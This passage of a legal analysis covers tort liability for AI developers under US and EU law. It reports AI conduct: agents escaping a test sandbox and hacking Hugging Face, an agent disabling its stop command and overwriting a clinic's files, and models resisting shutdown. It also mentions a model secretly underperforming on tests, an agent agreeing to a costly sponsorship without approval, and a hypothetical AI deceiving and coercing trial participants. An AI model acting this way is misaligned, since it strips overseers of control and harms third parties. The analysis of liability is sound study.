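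Published evidence can put every developer on notice, including those that ran no tests of their own. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta came too late to show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, but a developer that runs a similar test today would find it very hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

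### The Hand formula

To decide whether a developer breached its duty, a court asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is due when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the relevant probability is how much the precaution would reduce the chance of harm.

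Suppose that a developer could cut every route from its test network to the internet at a cost of $1 million, and that an escape would cost outsiders $40 million. The figures here and in the table are invented:

| Situation | Precaution | Burden | Reduction in probability | Expected loss avoided | Is the precaution due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent has ever escaped | Isolate the network | $1 million | 1 percentage point | $400,000 | No |
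| Agents have reached the internet once | Isolate the network | $1 million | 5 percentage points | $2 million | Yes |
| An alert shows agents misusing a server | Pause the test for two days | $50,000 | 0.5 percentage points | $200,000 | Yes |

The developer has a duty to isolate the network after the first escape because it now has reason to think another is more likely, even though the cost of isolation and the possible loss are unchanged. A cheap precaution is required even when the loss is much less likely. At $50,000, the pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 800 chance of preventing a $40 million loss. OpenAI may therefore find the advice on 27 June that the ExploitGym run did not have to stop harder to defend than the original design of its network. OpenAI says the design balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time, because some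 tasks needed web browsing or software packages.

Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is mainly useful for showing which facts the two sides should argue about.

### When nobody knows the probability

A developer may have had no idea how likely an escape was. The formula can still help, because dividing the burden by the loss gives the break-even reduction in risk. In the invented example, that is $1 million divided by $40 million, or 2.5 percentage points. The court then only has to decide whether isolation would have cut the risk by more than that, which is easier than estimating an exact figure.

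Experts may disagree about how much isolation would reduce the risk. Suppose one testifies that it would have cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points and another says 20, and the court finds them equally credible. On the lower estimate, isolation would prevent an expected $40,000 in harm, too little for negligence law to require it. On the higher estimate, it would prevent $8 million. A court that averages the two would get about $4 million and require isolation, almost entirely because of the higher estimate.

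The result depends even more on guesswork when the possible loss is catastrophic. A one-in-5,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $2 million, which alone would justify isolating the network. But nobody can measure such a probability for a new kind of model, and the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster. Courts avoid this problem partly by disregarding risks that are "far-fetched or fanciful", a phrase from the Australian case *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). The risk of an escape is not far-fetched or fanciful here, because an escape of the same kind had already happened in May.

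Uncertainty can also create a duty to find out more. If a $20,000 test would show whether agents can leave the sandbox, skipping it may itself be careless.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the burden of precaution is as hard to estimate as the probability of harm. Nobody can inspect billions of parameters to make sure a model never errs, and a doctor cannot check a diagnosis based on patterns too subtle for humans to see. Courts may then assume from the accident itself that someone was careless. This objection is strong when the precaution is to make a model behave or to check its work, but much weaker for containment, because engineers can estimate the cost of a disconnected network without understanding how the model works inside.

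### Custom, safety frameworks and statutes

A developer will often point out in its defense that its competitors do the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Hand held that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta show that weak containment was common in 2026, that may help OpenAI with a jury, but it would not settle whether OpenAI was negligent.

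A developer's published safety framework can also be used as evidence against the developer. Courts generally let claimants show that a company broke its own rules, but don't treat this as proof of negligence. If breaking a rule were automatically negligent, companies would write weaker rules.

California courts presume that a company was negligent if it violated a statute, the violation caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. A late report to a regulator would seldom meet that test, because even a timely report would usually come after the damage. Complying with a statute normally shows only that a company did the minimum.

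Htin would give more weight to general standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. A developer that followed a recognized standard would have some initial evidence of reasonable care. One that did not would have to disprove negligence whenever its system caused harm that nobody could explain. Companies would know in advance what to do. But these frameworks mostly describe how to identify and manage risks, so a developer could document every step and still leave a route from its test network to the internet.

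### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Most scholars who write about AI liability want something stricter than negligence. Gabriel Weil, a leading critic, argues that in negligence cases courts consider only whether a company took reasonable precautions while carrying on an activity, not whether it should have carried on the activity at all. If current science offers no way to predict or prevent a model's behaviour, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and victims would lose in the cases where the technology is most dangerous.

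Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground injured a woman in the street. The club was not liable because balls rarely left the ground, but Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played there without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer told a court that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead claim to have taken reasonable precautions, presumably because jurors would react badly to a company that released something it could not control.

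Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit. They might then withhold useful abilities, such as help with diagnosing illness. The objection is weaker for a claim over an escaped test agent, because society gains little from an agent's ability to escape its sandbox. It applies somewhat to the testing itself, since the public benefits when a developer learns how dangerous its model is.

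Ramakrishnan defends negligence as a standard but wants courts to change it. One proposal would help claimants who know what a model did but not what went wrong inside the company. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, a jury could infer without further evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. Hugging Face could establish the malfunction by proving the break-in. OpenAI could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care, which would not be a defence under strict liability.

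### The incentive to test less

Every internal test that reveals a danger may become evidence that the developer could have foreseen it. A developer that never looked for escapes would have fewer warnings in its files for a claimant to find. Ramakrishnan expects liability to add to the commercial pressure that already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This is especially worrying because governments and the public depend on developers to discover what their models can do.

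American courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by showing that the defendant took a precaution after the accident, because allowing this would discourage companies from making things safer. Hugging Face therefore could not prove OpenAI's carelessness by pointing to the more isolated sandboxes that OpenAI promised in August. If OpenAI denied that better isolation was feasible, however, Hugging Face could use them to show that it was. Tests that a company runs before an accident generally have no comparable protection.

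Avoiding tests is still risky. A court may find that a careful developer would have run them, and outsiders' published results can make the danger foreseeable. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule should also reduce the advantage of ignorance, since a claimant could reach a jury without internal test results. But internal results could still raise the damages if they showed that the developer knew of the danger and went ahead. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule can fully solve the problem, and that regulators or independent experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating properly.

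### The "reasonable agent" standard

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a more concrete test of reasonable care, based on whether the developer built certain features into its agent. The agent would have to describe its plan and get a person's approval before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible, affects third parties, or has significant financial or legal consequences. It would also have to disclose its sources and uncertainty when giving advice, check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody could secretly alter.

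One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A step requiring the agent to ask for his approval would have prevented this, and a court could check whether the agent had one without having to understand how the model works.

The standard fits the freight case less well. Overwriting the clinic's files was irreversible and affected a third party, so the agent should have asked first. But the freight company's employee might have approved the request without realizing whose files they were. The agent had already disabled one control that got in its way, and it might have disabled the approval step too. Yao's features work best for an agent that misunderstands its authority. When an agent undermines oversight, a court would also have to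 ask whether the agent was able to disable the controls.

Yao accepts that users who knowingly switch off approvals may bear part of the blame, but would not treat that choice as permission for everything the agent does afterwards. OpenAI ran its tests without the system its products use to review risky actions. It could perhaps have required approval for any action outside the named target and still measured how well the agents attacked that target.

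### Does the model's own act break the chain of causation?

A company that carelessly fails to guard against an event cannot normally escape liability by arguing that the event broke the chain of causation. OpenAI might make that argument about the agents' decision to attack Hugging Face, but containment exists to stop agents from doing such things.

A defendant can be liable for negligence even when the harm comes through another person's free choice. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped at night and damaged a yacht, allegedly because the officers supervising them had gone to bed. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, since damage to nearby boats was a very likely result of failing to supervise the offenders. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the argument that its choice relieves the developer of responsibility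 is even weaker.

Hugging Face would have more trouble proving that a particular precaution would have prevented the attack. The agents escaped in July through a different flaw from the one they used in June, so a better repair of the June flaw might not have stopped them. Disconnecting the package server from the internet would probably have closed both routes. More alerts might not have helped if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

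In the freight case, a working stop command would have saved only the files the agent had not yet overwritten. To recover damages for the rest, the clinic would have to rely on an earlier failure, such as giving the agent access to storage it did not need.

### Purely financial loss

Even a careless developer may owe nothing if the victim lost only money. Courts generally allow claims for financial loss that follows from injury or property damage, but deny most claims for financial loss alone. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen cut a power cable and shut down an English factory. The factory recovered damages for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the profit on metal it could not process while the power was off. The California Supreme Court applied a similar rule in 2019, denying claims by businesses that lost customers after a gas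 leak near Los Angeles. Without such a rule, one accident could lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of people.

Most of Hugging Face's known losses were cleanup costs. It could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its systems, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property that can be physically damaged. The same dispute would arise over the clinic's lost files. California makes an exception for some special relationships, mainly where the defendant's work was meant to benefit the claimant, but OpenAI's tests were not meant to benefit Hugging Face.

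Ramakrishnan considers this a serious gap. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer has no claim under existing negligence law, and nobody can sue the agent for fraud. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cover agents whose actions would be intentional wrongs or crimes if the agents were legal persons. Hacking would qualify, so Hugging Face might recover its costs, but a business that only lost customers during an outage presumably would not. The proposed duty is to take care when *releasing* agents, so courts would have to extend it to agents that escape from a test.

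### Blaming the human supervisor

After an accident, a company may blame the person who was supposed to be supervising the system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a supervisor who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system.

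People's attention drifts when they watch machines that nearly always work, and they trust machines too much. In a 2016 experiment that Htin describes, a robot that had already malfunctioned led people through a simulated fire, and every participant followed it toward a blocked exit instead of using a marked one. Laws that require human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk uses, do not ensure that people can oversee the system effectively.

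The agents in the Hugging Face attack posted more than nine messages and files a minute, day and night, for about five days. No human supervisor could have read them all. Negligence law doesn't require the impossible, so a supervisor who missed the attack because of this volume would not have been careless. A court should look instead at the decision to run tens of thousands of agents without a monitor that could keep up with them.

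OpenAI would still be liable as an employer if the staff who let the run continue on 27 June were careless, and a court could also ask what training and authority the company had given them.

Htin would treat a deployer as negligent if it appointed a supervisor without designing the job for human abilities, and would require deployers to train supervisors to respond when the system fails. The freight company's employee noticed the problem and sent the stop command. If the developer argues that the employee should then have cut off the agent's access to the storage, that criticism is fair only if the employee had permission to do so and knew how.

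## Product liability: when a model that resists control is defective

The clinic could sue the developer over the model itself, which would avoid the argument about what the employee should have done. Product liability requires the maker of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes, often without proof that anyone at the company was careless. The clinic would have to show that the model is a product, that the developer supplied it, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of harm the law compensates. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Software is a product under a new European directive, but the directive excludes most business losses, including the clinic's.

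### Is a model a product?

American product liability developed around physical goods. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, which many courts follow, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, though it can also include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Rodgers v Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring algorithm used in New Jersey's bail decisions was not a product, partly because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially.

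In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old died by suicide following long exchanges with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in its output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

That distinction would help the clinic, whose complaint does not depend on anything the agent told anyone. The agent changed a setting and overwrote files, which is much like a mechanical malfunction. If the agent had falsely reported that it had stopped, the claim would be harder to classify, because part of the harm would come from what it wrote.

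The developer could also argue that it sells a service, since customers usually reach a large model over the internet and never receive a copy. McCarty (2026) notes in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* that software supplied as a service has typically been less exposed to liability than products.

In the EU, neither argument would work. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, lists software as a product. One of its recitals (explanatory passages that guide courts but do not bind them) adds that this applies whether customers keep the software on a device or use it through the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover pure information, such as the content of an e-book, or free open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

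The provider of a model and the provider of the agent built on it may be different companies, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. If a defective model makes the agent defective, an injured person can claim the whole loss from either company.

### Models that cause harm before release

In American law, strict product liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so Hugging Face would have no ordinary product liability claim over them. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but OpenAI could argue that it never supplied the version used in the test, which lacked the usual safeguards.

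The directive has a similar gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing on the market means first supplying the product in the EU in the course of business. Putting into service means first using it there in the course of business, before anyone has supplied it there. A company that develops a product for its own use can be a "manufacturer", so a claimant might argue that a developer testing an unreleased model in Paris had put it into service. Testing the model entirely on American servers would fall outside the definition.

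The EU's Court of Justice gave this argument some support in *Veedfald* (2001), under the old directive. A Danish public authority made a fluid for flushing kidneys before transplant and used it in its own hospital. The fluid ruined a kidney, and the authority argued that it had never put the product into circulation. The Court disagreed because the hospital had used the fluid to treat a patient. But the Court also said that a producer is exempt when someone uses a product contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture is complete, which describes an escaped test model fairly well. A developer would be in a weaker position if its staff already relied on the unreleased model for everyday work.

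*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the European debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, called for a liability act that covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Act imposes duties on developers but does not give victims a right to compensation.

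### What counts as a defect in American law

American courts recognize manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care. Copies of a model are identical, so the freight company did not receive a faulty copy. But if the developer's published specification requires its models to accept shutdown, the clinic could argue that a model that disables a stop command departs from the design. Herbosch thinks the distinction between manufacturing and design defects fits AI poorly, and sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The developer would reply that courts normally treat a flaw in every unit as a design defect, and would probably be right under present law.

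Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test helps the clinic, because people expect an off switch to work. In *Soule v General Motors* (1994), however, the California Supreme Court limited the test in that state to cases where jurors can judge the product from everyday experience. The developer would argue that few people have settled expectations about how an AI agent treats its own settings.

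Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and the cost of a safer one. The calculation resembles the Hand formula but applies to the product instead of the company's conduct. Many states also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. In California, by contrast, once claimants prove that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

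A reasonable alternative design is hard to describe when nobody designed the feature that failed. No one at the developer wrote an instruction to disable stop commands, so the clinic's expert can't point to a faulty line of code. The expert could propose different training, but would have to show that the retrained model would have obeyed the command and remained useful. Few people outside a large AI company could afford that experiment. Results from rival models help a little. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, some models obeyed far more shutdown requests than others, which suggests that a more obedient model was possible but doesn't show which change in training would have produced one.

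The clinic would do better to propose a change outside the model, such as a stop mechanism supplied by the developer that runs on a separate system and that the agent has no permission to alter. An engineer can build and price such a mechanism without knowing why the model resists. The developer would object that the fault lay in the installation, because the freight company left the stop command accessible to the agent. The clinic could answer that it was foreseeable that some customers would install the software badly, especially if the developer's own tests had shown what the agent might do.

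A failure to warn may be easier to prove. If a developer knows that its agent sometimes disables stop commands, or that a particular instruction prevents this, it should tell its customers. The clinic would have to show that the developer knew or should have known about this behavior, and that the freight company would have acted on a warning. In practice, design and warning claims come close to negligence because they depend heavily on what the developer could have foreseen and done.

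### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat all AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim for them. Its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that shutdown resistance was not part of the design merely because nobody intended it.

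Under the bill, a claimant alleging careless design would have to prove a reasonable alternative design, unless the design used was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill has a separate strict liability claim for products in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition, which applies even if the developer took all possible care. Read literally, the bill does not require proof of an alternative design for the strict liability claim, and courts would have to decide whether Congress meant this.

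The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the clinic would not have to argue that its files were property. However, the section on who may sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. This is odd in a bill whose headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and it might leave an incorporated clinic without a claim of its own.

The bill also would not close the gap for unreleased models. It covers developers that build AI for their own use, but it judges whether a product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". If it passed, it would apply to new lawsuits about earlier harm and leave states free to enact stronger protections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

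On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as only introduced. It also listed a rival bill, the RISE Act, which would give some developers conditional immunity from civil liability. Each bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027.

Two proposals from October 2026 face the same deadline. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Because the bill covers operators, it might apply to a company that tests its own unreleased model. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers.

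### Defects under the European directive

The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", and a correction made the start one day earlier.) Older models stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, unless their makers later change them enough to count as new products.

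All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other states had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the total has probably risen. If a state misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

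A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including these:

| Factor in the directive | A question it raises about shutdown resistance |
|---|---|
| Design, technical features and instructions | Could the agent alter its own stop command, and did the instructions explain how to prevent this? |
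| Reasonably foreseeable use | Would ordinary customers connect the agent to shared storage? |
| Ability to learn or acquire new features after release | Did the agent begin to resist only after it gained a memory or new tools? |
| Effect of other products used with it | How does the agent behave alongside other agents or monitoring software? |
| When the product left the maker's control | Could the developer still have changed the model when the harm occurred? |
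| Safety and cybersecurity requirements | Did the law require a working means of stopping the agent? |
| Recalls and similar interventions | Had a regulator or the developer already withdrawn the model? |
| Failure of a product meant to prevent damage | Did a separately sold stop mechanism or monitor fail to work? |

In a recital about products that learn, the European Parliament and Council state that a maker should remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. This directly answers the responsibility gap, at least for products. A developer might argue that the recital does not apply to a model whose internal settings stay fixed after release, but it would have trouble persuading a court that the public expects less safety from a model that was unpredictable from the start.

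A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so the developer could not avoid liability by listing shutdown resistance as a known side effect. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the clinic would need to show more than a competing model's higher test score.

An agent can also be defective because it lacks the safety that European law requires. Nannini and colleagues identify a risk that reinforcement learning will lead agents to evade oversight. This is a problem for developers of high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires effective human oversight of those systems. An agent that tidies delivery records is probably not high-risk, so the clinic would have to argue that the agent lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect.

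#### Updates and continuing control

The maker of a physical product can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive largely removes this defence for hosted models. While a maker can still supply updates, it keeps control of the product and remains liable for defects caused by its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update in March led a model to resist shutdown, the developer could not escape liability by proving that the model behaved well at its launch in January.

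The directive does not require manufacturers to issue updates, but a developer that left a known tendency uncorrected might have to pay for the harm. The developer would have a better defence if a customer running its own copy of the model failed to install a fix. A customer that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then puts it to use can become liable as a manufacturer.

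#### The state-of-the-art defence

A maker is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a developer does not strengthen this defence by skipping its own tests. Published experiments make it hard to argue that shutdown resistance in general was undiscoverable.

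It also does not help the developer that nobody knows how to fix the problem. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the equivalent defence to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded, because the industry knew that reused bottles could have hairline cracks, even if inspection could not find every one. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its models sometimes resist shutdown could not rely on being unable to predict when they will.

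The defence is most plausible for a scheming model. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, the developer may have had no way to discover how it would behave in use. OpenAI has admitted that it would probably not catch GPT-6 Astra secretly underperforming on tests. The defence might therefore protect developers from liability for the models that are best at deceiving them. A court could avoid this by defining the defect more broadly, as a capacity to deceive testers. Researchers already know that some models have this capacity.

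The result may also depend on the country, because member states can keep or introduce exceptions to the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

### The freight case in both systems

Suppose the developer first offers the agent for sale on 10 December 2026 and the freight company licenses it the same week. In the United States, the clinic could sue the developer without having bought the agent, because courts generally allow bystanders to bring product liability claims. A court that followed the Florida ruling could treat the agent as a product. The clinic would then argue that people expect a stop command to work, and would point to the separate stop mechanism as a reasonable alternative design.

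Since that mechanism would not have saved the files already overwritten, the clinic would also want to show that entering folders outside the task was a defect. To get past the rule against recovering purely financial loss, it would still have to persuade the court that destroying data damages property. The freight company used the product but did not sell it, so the clinic would need another kind of claim against the company, most likely negligence.

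A clinic run as a company has no claim under the EU directive, which compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings. A vet who owned the practice personally would also fail, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Both claims would fail even though the agent is a product, the developer supplied it, and a court could well find it defective, which the directive's special rules on disclosure and presumptions help claimants prove. The company or the vet could still sue under national law, usually by proving fault.

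The result changes if the agent also overwrote family photographs that a private customer kept on the same storage. She could recover her material losses, such as the cost of restoring the files, though she might have none if she had a backup. National law would determine whether she could recover anything for the photographs' sentimental value. Neither the freight company's carelessness nor any contract between the two companies would reduce what the developer owed her.

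She might have another claim if the clinic, after losing its records, gave her dog a drug it was allergic to. Her dog is not professional property, so the directive could cover its death or injury if national law treats it as her property. The directive would still exclude the clinic's own patient files.

The directive limits compensation for data more than for physical property. If an agent ruined a laptop that a translator used both at work and at home, she could recover the laptop's value, but she could not get compensation for lost files that she used for work, even if she also used them privately. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data but not its exposure, so the people whose Hugging Face credentials the OpenAI agents used would have no claim under it for that exposure alone.

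### Resistance that harms nobody

Suppose the freight company had backed everything up and restored the clinic's files within minutes at no cost. The agent would still have disabled its stop command, and most people would call it defective. But product liability compensates harm, so the clinic would have nothing to claim in either system. The freight company might sue for breach of contract if the developer had promised that the agent would stop on command.

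European law has allowed some compensation before a defect causes an accident. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that courts could treat a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator as defective if it belonged to a product group with an abnormal risk of failure, without proof that the device itself was faulty. It also held that the maker could have to pay for the surgery to replace the device. The new directive's recitals take the same approach to products from the same production series.

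Copies of a model are like products in a production series, and are more alike than any two pacemakers. But the same model can behave differently in different setups, as Claude Fable 5 did with and without a signature check. Proving that one customer's agent was defective would therefore not prove that every other customer's was. The directive also would not cover the cost of replacing an agent that had harmed nobody, since it excludes damage to the defective product itself and purely financial loss.

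An agent that ignores a false stop request from an outsider is working properly, so resistance is not always a defect. An agent that obeys such requests may itself be defective, because a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective under the directive. A court would have to consider whether the person who gave the order had authority to stop the agent, and whether the developer had given the agent a reliable way to check.

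## Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance

Negligence requires carelessness and product liability requires a defect, but a few older rules require neither. Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with dynamite has to pay when a neighbour gets hurt, however careful they were. If those rules covered AI, the clinic could win without showing what the developer should have done differently.

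### Abnormally dangerous activities

The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. English courts now confine it to harm to land, which excludes most claims about AI. American courts turned it into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Under the American Law Institute's latest version, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, the activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

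Training a frontier model is not a common activity, because few companies can afford the computing power, but running AI agents may soon become one. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, calls the common-use exception a serious policy mistake because it exempts dangerous activities from strict liability merely for being widespread (Shavell 2024). An earlier version of the paper found that no other country limits strict liability in this way (Shavell 2018).

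The risk condition is harder to meet. Gabriel Weil, the leading advocate of strict liability for AI, believes the evidence supports it, but concedes that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation". The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts probably will not go that far under current law if they believe AI benefits society.

California courts use an older test with six factors, including the activity's value to the community and whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. Reasonable care was the decisive factor in *Edwards v. Post Transportation Co* (1991), where a driver pumped sulfuric acid into the wrong tank and the resulting gas severely injured a worker. The California Court of Appeal agreed that the acid was highly dangerous and not in common use, but rejected strict liability because experts testified that proper handling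 removed the danger. The court reasoned that negligence law is enough when an activity is dangerous only if somebody is careless.

OpenAI could argue that strict liability does not fit its tests because care could have eliminated the risk, since disconnecting the package server from the internet would probably have kept the agents in. Evidence that a simple precaution would have prevented the attack therefore strengthens Hugging Face's negligence claim but weakens its strict liability claim. Strict liability suits a released model better, because customers connect it to their own systems and the developer cannot isolate it. If nobody knows how to train a model that always accepts shutdown, careful training cannot eliminate the risk that it will resist.

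Even a favourable ruling might not help Hugging Face or the clinic. The rule covers physical harm, so both would again have to argue that data is property. The harm must also be the kind that makes the activity dangerous. A judge who considered frontier models abnormally dangerous because they might help someone build a bioweapon might not extend the rule to a clinic's patient files.

### The animal analogy

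People who keep wild animals in California are liable "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals", according to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024). For domestic animals, the claimant must also prove that the animal had an unusually dangerous tendency and that its keeper knew or should have known of it, according to the council's *Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Domestic Animal With Dangerous Propensities* (2025).

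A model that has disabled stop commands in its developer's own tests resembles a dog that has bitten before. But if most leading models sometimes resist shutdown, the tendency is normal for the category, and California courts apply negligence rather than strict liability to an animal's normal traits. The clinic would then have to argue that AI agents as a class are like wild animals. The law classes animals as wild partly because they are likely to injure people unless restrained, and nobody has shown that about AI agents in general.

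Livestock may be a better comparison for agents that escape, because an owner is strictly liable for physical harm that wandering cattle do on someone else's land. In the online discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one commenter objected that AI is a machine and that the law does not impose strict liability for malfunctioning machines. Another replied that a tractor sent to plant seeds does not break into a neighbour's shed to steal some.

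The essay *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability* rejects all such analogies. Tigers and dynamite had already hurt people when courts made their keepers and users strictly liable. Everyone agrees that they are dangerous, but catastrophic risk from AI is disputed. The Hugging Face attack weakens this objection for escapes, but it does not settle how likely a catastrophe is.

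A legislature could impose strict liability without relying on an analogy. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, describes a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that he helped design. The claimant would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The original developer would then be liable. The clinic might succeed under such a law, because a person who overwrote its files could be liable. Ignoring the freight company's stop command would probably not be enough alone, because that is not a tort when a human does it.

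### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Strict liability does little to deter harms too large for anyone to pay for. A model that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Once damages exceed everything a company has, a larger disaster costs it nothing more. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes that developers pay for such risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

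Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part instead of telling its supervisors. Some become ill, and they can sue for their injuries. But the system was willing to deceive people to complete its task, and its developer could not have been confident that this would come to light through such limited harm.

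Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for the punitive damages due to one claimant:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the claimant's punitive damages.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm, meaning its size multiplied by its probability when the developer trained or deployed the system.
- CP is the claimant's ordinary compensation.
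- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if halving the expected injury halves that risk, and 0.2 if it reduces the risk by only 10%.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

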